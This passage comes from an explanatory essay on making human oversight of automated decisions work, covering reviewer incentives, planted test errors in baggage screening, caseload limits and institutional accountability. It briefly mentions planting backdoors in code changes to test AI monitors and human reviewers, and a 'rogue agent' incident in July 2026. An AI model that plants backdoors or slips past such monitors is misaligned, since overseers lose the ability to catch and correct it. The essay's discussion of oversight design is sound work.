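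The reasons made evaluators agree with GPT-4 more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the reasons increased agreement only on criteria that called for personal judgement, by 12 percentage points. Experts responded in much the same way as other evaluators.

Evaluators with AI still made better decisions than those without it, so the extra agreement was not necessarily harmful. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are right, reviewers who accept ten more at random will make about nine good decisions and one bad one. But a company could get the same benefit by automating the decision. Explanations improve the human check only if they make people more willing to accept good recommendations than bad ones.

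GPT-4's reasons were poorly suited to this. Lane and colleagues explain that the model generated them by the same process as its recommendations, so they were plausible stories that did not reveal how it had reached its answer. The reasons could therefore be as fluent for a wrong recommendation as for a right one. Lane and colleagues also found signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject promising but unconventional entries.

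Reasons may work better when a reviewer can check them. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if GPT-4 had given reasons. They may have checked the reasons and found them weak, or they may already have disagreed and looked for support. Still, a loan clerk can probably do more with a link to the payslip behind a refusal than with a paragraph about the applicant's finances.

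### Planted errors

Many airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the screen immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again with the planted item removed from the image. The software also records the planted items she misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few.

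Planting items also makes threats less rare, so signal detection theory predicts that screeners will react to weaker evidence. If one bag in a million contained a real bomb, the factor (1 − p)/p would be about a million. With planted items in 2.9% of bags, it falls to about 33.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how well they caught people the airport had instructed to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good field evidence that planted errors measure how well people check, but it does not show that planting errors makes people check better.

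A fair score for one person takes many trials. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that differences in scores reflect only real differences between people. Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that becomes k times longer, starting from reliability r:

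new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Raising the test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a test 3.9 times as long, or about 390 planted images. At the airport's rate of planting, a screener would see that many in roughly 13,300 bags. At the same rate, a loan clerk who read 30 files a day would need almost two years to see as many planted errors. A bank could plant errors more often, or it could use the results to judge the workload it sets for the whole team rather than to judge individual clerks.

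Planted errors also need to look real, or reviewers will learn to tell them from genuine ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report that about one airport image in six looked artificial, although Buser and colleagues put the share at about a third. The effect on detection seems small, since Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated from a simulated task with 83 screeners that removing the most telling flaw would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

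*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out a more basic limit of planted errors, which test only whether people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer of AI-written research might get good at finding planted sign errors and still miss a new kind of mistake.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies plant flaws, such as a backdoor hidden in a code change, to see whether automated monitors or human reviewers find them. Anthropic ran a single trial of this kind with paid coders, most of whom approved a dangerous command. A company that relies on its own staff would need to test them repeatedly.

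### Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads

EU rules let airport screeners review X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) describe the limit as a precaution that lacks clear evidence. In their simulation, screeners worked for an hour without getting worse, whether or not they took breaks.

Results from real checkpoints were less reassuring. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. The share they detected fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. These results and the more reassuring ones could both be true if a steady flow of bags tires screeners more than time alone does. A rule that limits only the length of a shift would then leave out workload, an important part of the problem.

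For office reviewers, the number of cases probably matters more than the length of a shift. Ben Green, a public policy scholar (not the Marc Green who analysed the Tempe crash), named tight schedules and heavy caseloads as reasons human oversight can fail, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). If a proper check takes ten minutes, one person can do 42 in a seven-hour day. A deployer can calculate this limit before hiring anyone, and a regulator can compare it with the number of files each reviewer signs.

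Having enough time does not guarantee a good check. The physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, and many still deferred to bad advice.

### Making it safe to disagree

Reviewers with enough time and evidence may still stay quiet if disagreement could cost them. Suppose a reviewer thinks the machine is wrong with probability p. If she overrides it and turns out to be mistaken, she suffers a cost K, such as a reprimand. If she lets a wrong decision through, she suffers a cost L, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. A reviewer who considers only her own interests will override the machine when:

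pqL > (1 − p)K

Suppose a reviewer would lose as much from a wrong override as from a missed error that her employer discovers. If the employer discovers 5% of missed errors, she will override only when she is more than 95% sure that the machine is wrong. If the employer discovers none, she will never override. The employer can make overriding less risky for her by not penalising overrides made in good faith, and can discover more missed errors by auditing a sample of approvals or planting errors in the cases she reviews.

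*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists authority and willingness to act among the preconditions for stopping a machine, and warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting its output quickly. The paper recommends conditions for good oversight but does not test whether protecting staff leads to better decisions. Interviews by Lee and colleagues offer indirect support for such protection, since a recruiting director with formal discretion felt that departing from the system's choice, rather than following it, needed defending. Employers should not set a quota of overrides, because reviewers who overturn too many correct decisions do more harm than good.

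Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as machines improve. Suppose that checking a case takes effort that a reviewer values at $1, that a check catches every error, and that the employer can see only whether the final decision was right. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right decision by two percentage points. A bonus for right decisions must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile, and the employer has to pay it on almost every case. If the machine errs in one case in a thousand, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

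Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this general problem a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company might rationally respond by relying entirely on the AI and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Planting errors is a cheaper solution, because the employer knows the right answer and can reward the reviewer for finding it.

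### A second reviewer

Two people can catch more errors than one if they don't miss the same ones. If each catches half of a machine's errors and their misses are unrelated, a quarter get through. But two clerks who see the same score on the same screen will often make the same mistake. The second clerk is more useful if she gets different information, for instance by phoning the applicant.

Each reviewer may also relax because someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found that two official overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. This was a design exercise, so they did not measure the risk.

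The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches separately, but they may both rely on the same evidence. By contrast, the outsider who ran the rogue agent's code in isolation in July 2026 had evidence that a second person reading the same code might have missed.

### Proof before reliance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should not assume any of these measures work. He says that people are often unable to provide the oversight policies expect, and that requiring it anyway gives false reassurance about flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms do.

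Green would move the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution through a two-stage process. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight is effective. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

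An agency needs roughly 100 errors with known answers to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, the agency would have to establish the right answer in about 5,000 real cases or plant 100 errors.

The agency would also have to say in advance what counts as success. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards. People using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people working unaided. The physicians in their study missed the first standard while the AI was working well, scoring 81% to the AI's 90%. After the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done unaided. An agency that chose its standard afterwards could therefore call the arrangement a success in both periods.

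Green's proposal would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. An agency might also test alert volunteers who do much better than tired staff will a year later, though repeating the test after launch would help. Members of the public may struggle to judge technical evidence, but they can reasonably ask how many minutes a reviewer gets per case.

Green's proposal covers only government, so it would not apply to Cigna or a bank, but its central idea, that an institution should produce its evidence before anyone is harmed, could. The Amsterdam court expected Uber to show that its reviewers had really decided, but only after drivers had lost their work.

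### Oversight beyond the person at the screen

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* could help an organisation decide what it needs to prove. It came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a person's presence alone is not enough. They divide the work of oversight into at least three layers, using a hospital as an example.

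| Layer | Example of who watches | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist reading one patient's scan | Correct the AI-generated report |
| Systemic | A system designer following performance over many cases | Redesign or retrain the system |
| Compliance | A compliance officer using patient reports | Order the hospital to have the system retrained |

People in every layer need the information, skill and authority to check the machine, and an action they can take in the time available.

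The heart-sound trial shows why one layer may not be enough. If a system's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, a doctor who sees ten patients should expect four errors instead of one, and she might put them down to bad luck. A hospital that follows up 1,000 patients should expect 400 instead of 100. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, because they can monitor a system across many patients. Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for the idea.

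Gaube and colleagues also turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find gaps such as the unclear roles in hiring. They have not yet shown that organisations using the template cause less harm, and they accept that human oversight cannot be effective in some settings.

### Removing the nominal human

If nobody can make the human check work, a deployer could drop it, automate the decision openly, and pay for the harm its errors cause. Customers would no longer mistake a signature for a review, and no clerk would take the blame for a decision she could not change. The deployer could also put the money it had spent on useless reviews toward a better system.

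Liability could also lead the deployer to keep worthwhile checks. Suppose a machine makes 200 errors a year that each do $1,000 of harm, and a proper review costing $60,000 would prevent half of them without overturning any correct decisions. A deployer that pays for all the harm saves $100,000 in damages by reviewing, which is more than the review costs. But if only 5% of victims claim, it saves only $5,000 and will drop the review. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. Liability works as intended only if victims discover the errors and can afford to claim, or if a regulator acts on their behalf.

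Compensation also comes late, and money does not replace everything a person can lose. The applicant who went bankrupt after a hurricane needs a loan now, and needs to tell someone about circumstances the software did not account for. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that researchers on human oversight concentrate too much on the professional who uses the system, and should also study whether the person affected can understand, question and help reshape the decision. Green, too, rejects removing the human as a general answer, while accepting full automation for some decisions.

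This objection supports keeping a person who can hear a case, but that person need not sign every decision. Spending one minute on each of 10,000 decisions takes about 167 hours. In the same time, a reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each of 500 contested decisions. She would have new information from the applicant and enough time to use it. She would also need the authority to change the result, since otherwise she could only pass complaints along.

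Such a reviewer would not help people who never complain, who may include those with the least time, money or confidence. The deployer would therefore also have to check a random sample of uncontested decisions, and recheck similar cases whenever an appeal reveals a mistake. If van Terheyden's successful appeal had led Cigna to re-examine other refusals of the same blood test, it might have helped patients who never appealed.

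Appeals cannot protect someone from a harm that happens within seconds. Herzberg, for example, could not have contested the car's decision in Tempe. A deployer that removes the operator from a machine that can cause such harm has to show that the machine can detect its own failures and stop safely on its own.
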